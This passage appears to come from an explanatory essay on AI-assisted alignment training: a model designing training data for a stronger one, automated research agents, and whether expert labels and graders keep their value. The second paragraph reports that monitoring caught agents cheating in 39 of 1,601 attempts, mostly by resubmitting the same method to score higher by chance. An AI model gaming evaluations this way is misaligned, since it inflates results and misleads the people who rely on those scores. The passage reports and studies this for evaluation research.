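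In an early extension, a weaker model helped to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some training in good behaviour. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. The alignment score covers only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so 2,400 examples wouldn't necessarily replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

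The measurements depended on people, who decided which behaviours counted as failures and chose or built the benchmarks. They also had to guard against cheating, which a monitoring system confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues propose that people define the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also warn that a new or rare kind of failure has no benchmark, which leaves an automated researcher with nothing to improve.

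### Do expert labels lose their value?

The case that expert labels lose value once the model knows more than the expert is strongest for demonstrations. A developer gains little by paying a professional for seven hours of work that the model would match or beat about 85% of the time. Preference labels should lose value more slowly, as answers become so good that experts can't tell which of two is better. Weak-to-strong training partly solves this problem, but in 2023 it worked worst on preferences. If human research ideas no longer improve an automated search, experts' suggestions may lose value too, at least on problems with a clear score.

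The opposing case is that experts will spend less time labelling and more time setting standards and checking whatever does the labelling. They can sometimes do this checking even when the labeller is better than they are. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, the grader was right about 75% of the time and the experts 82%. A perfect grader would agree with the experts 82% of the time. Experts who are sometimes wrong can therefore detect a grader that is better than they are, because it agrees with them more often than they agree with one another.

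This check is affordable, since 400 one-hour comparisons would cost about $44,000. The check fails if the grader has learned the experts' mistakes, which is a serious risk for a grader trained to imitate them. Answers with deliberately inserted flaws provide a separate test, since the person who inserted each flaw knows where it is.

Setting standards is the more durable job, because part of it doesn't depend on knowing more. A model may estimate the risk to the man's kidneys better than any pharmacist, but doctors, patients and regulators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a week of less back pain. Standards that depend on facts, though, can become outdated. A rubric that pharmacists write today gives no credit for warning about an interaction that nobody has discovered. If a model discovers one, the pharmacists will need evidence they can check, such as laboratory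 measurements or patient records, before they can add it to the rubric. Until they do, training against the old rubric won't reward the model for mentioning it.
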